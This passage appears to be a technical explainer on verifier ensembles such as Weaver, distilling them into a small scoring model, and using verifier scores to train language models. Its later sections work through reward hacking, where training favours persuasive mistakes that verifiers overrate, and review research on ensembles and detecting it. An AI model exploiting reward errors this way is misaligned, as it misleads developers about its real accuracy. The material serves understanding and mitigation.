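Running 33 verifiers on 100 responses to every query takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model, with about 400 million parameters, to reproduce Weaver's output. It reads a query and a response together and predicts the probability Weaver assigned to the response being correct. Training it requires no new labels, but the model also learns Weaver's errors. If Weaver gives 0.95 where the true figure is 0.79, the small model will learn 0.95.

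They report in some passages that the small model keeps 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy, and in others that it keeps 98.7%. Their table of results gives slightly lower figures. The columns show selection accuracy after the small model was trained on 5%, 20% or 80% of each benchmark's queries.

| Benchmark | First response | 5% | 20% | 80% | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
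| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 42.6% | 52.7% | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 69.2% | 76.8% | 87.8% | 90.2% |

With 80% of the queries, the small model averages 86.0%, or 97.8% of Weaver's 87.9%. But taking the first response already gives 68.4%, so the small model keeps about 90% of Weaver's improvement. The reduction in computation is also smaller than the 99.97% in the paper's abstract. By the paper's own figures, the full set of verifiers uses 35.35 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations) per query and the small model uses 1.01, a reduction of 97%.

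The small model is useful only for queries much like those it trained on. When trained on 5% of the queries, it was no better than taking the first response, even though 5% of MATH500 provided 2,500 scored responses. It seems to need examples from across a benchmark before it can judge the rest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained and tested on queries from the same benchmarks, so their results don't show how the model would do on a new task, although they describe such models as generalizable.

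When the task changes, a developer using Weaver can run the verifiers on the new queries and re-estimate their error rates from how often they agree with each other. The small model has no separate verifiers to reweight, so the developer would have to run all the verifiers on many new queries and retrain the model. The developer could detect when the small model starts to disagree with the verifiers by occasionally running all of them on a sample of queries.

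### Training a model to raise the score

Developers also use verifiers to train models, either by rewarding responses that score well or by choosing which responses to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a reward model that fits its data well may still fail in training. The data cover responses that a model gave before training, and training then moves the model towards responses with high predicted reward, including those where the prediction is wrong. This is called reward hacking, and it can produce repetitive, wordy or exaggerated responses that score well but that people judge poorly.

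In the earlier example, 40% of responses were correct, 15% contained a persuasive mistake and the verifiers rejected the rest. Suppose the combined score is 0.8 for a correct response, 0.9 for one with a persuasive mistake and 0.3 for any other. A common training method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The smaller *β* is, the more strongly training favours high scores.

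| *β* | Average score | Correct | Persuasive mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.59 | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 53% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 58% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 27% | 73% |

At first, training mostly removes responses that the verifiers reject, and accuracy rises. Then it starts replacing correct responses with incorrect ones that the verifiers accept, and accuracy falls below its starting level while the combined score keeps rising.

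Calibration matters for training even when it doesn't affect selection. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving *β*, so if the scores are overconfident, training optimizes for them more strongly than the developer intended.

### Do ensembles prevent reward hacking?

Averaging helps when the verifiers make different errors. Suppose one of five verifiers scores the persuasive mistake 0.1 higher than a correct response, and the other four score the two equally. The average score is then only 0.02 higher for the mistake. With *β* at 0.05, 64% of responses would be correct after training instead of 27%. But if all five verifiers score the mistake 0.1 higher, averaging changes nothing. Even a difference of 0.02 lowers accuracy to 27% if *β* falls to 0.01.

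*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models often reduce overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before they are fine-tuned as reward models, but that a model trained against the ensemble can still exploit errors that all the members share.

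*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models are unbiased, the loss from training on their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of reward models. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many reward models.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how quickly the benefit runs out. If *J* judges have errors of the same size with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

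*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that number above two. In one test with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Some developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the judges disagree. This discourages responses that fool only some of the judges, but a response that fools all of them equally receives no penalty.

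Afrin and Shihab also tested selection on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A small model gave 32 responses to each problem and was right only 3% of the time. They compared every combination of five judges on 120 test problems. Selecting by the average score of all five gave a correct response for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 points better than single judges did on average. It also reduced how much the score overstated the quality of the selected response.

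Weighting the judges made no clear difference. The judge that had done best on separate problems scored 7.5%, CARE scored 9.2%, and three other rules each scored 10.8%. Each problem is worth 0.8 percentage points, so the test could not have detected a small benefit from weighting.

Selecting the best of 32 responses puts much less optimization pressure on the judges than training does. Afrin and Shihab also ran a small training experiment, but three runs were too few to show whether the ensemble helped. The recent theory explains why ensembles should reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

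A developer can detect reward hacking by labelling a random sample of new responses at intervals during training. In the table above, reducing *β* from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the average score by 0.06 but lowers accuracy by 32 points. With 100 independent labels at each stage, the measured change in accuracy would typically be off by about 7 points, so the fall would be easy to see.
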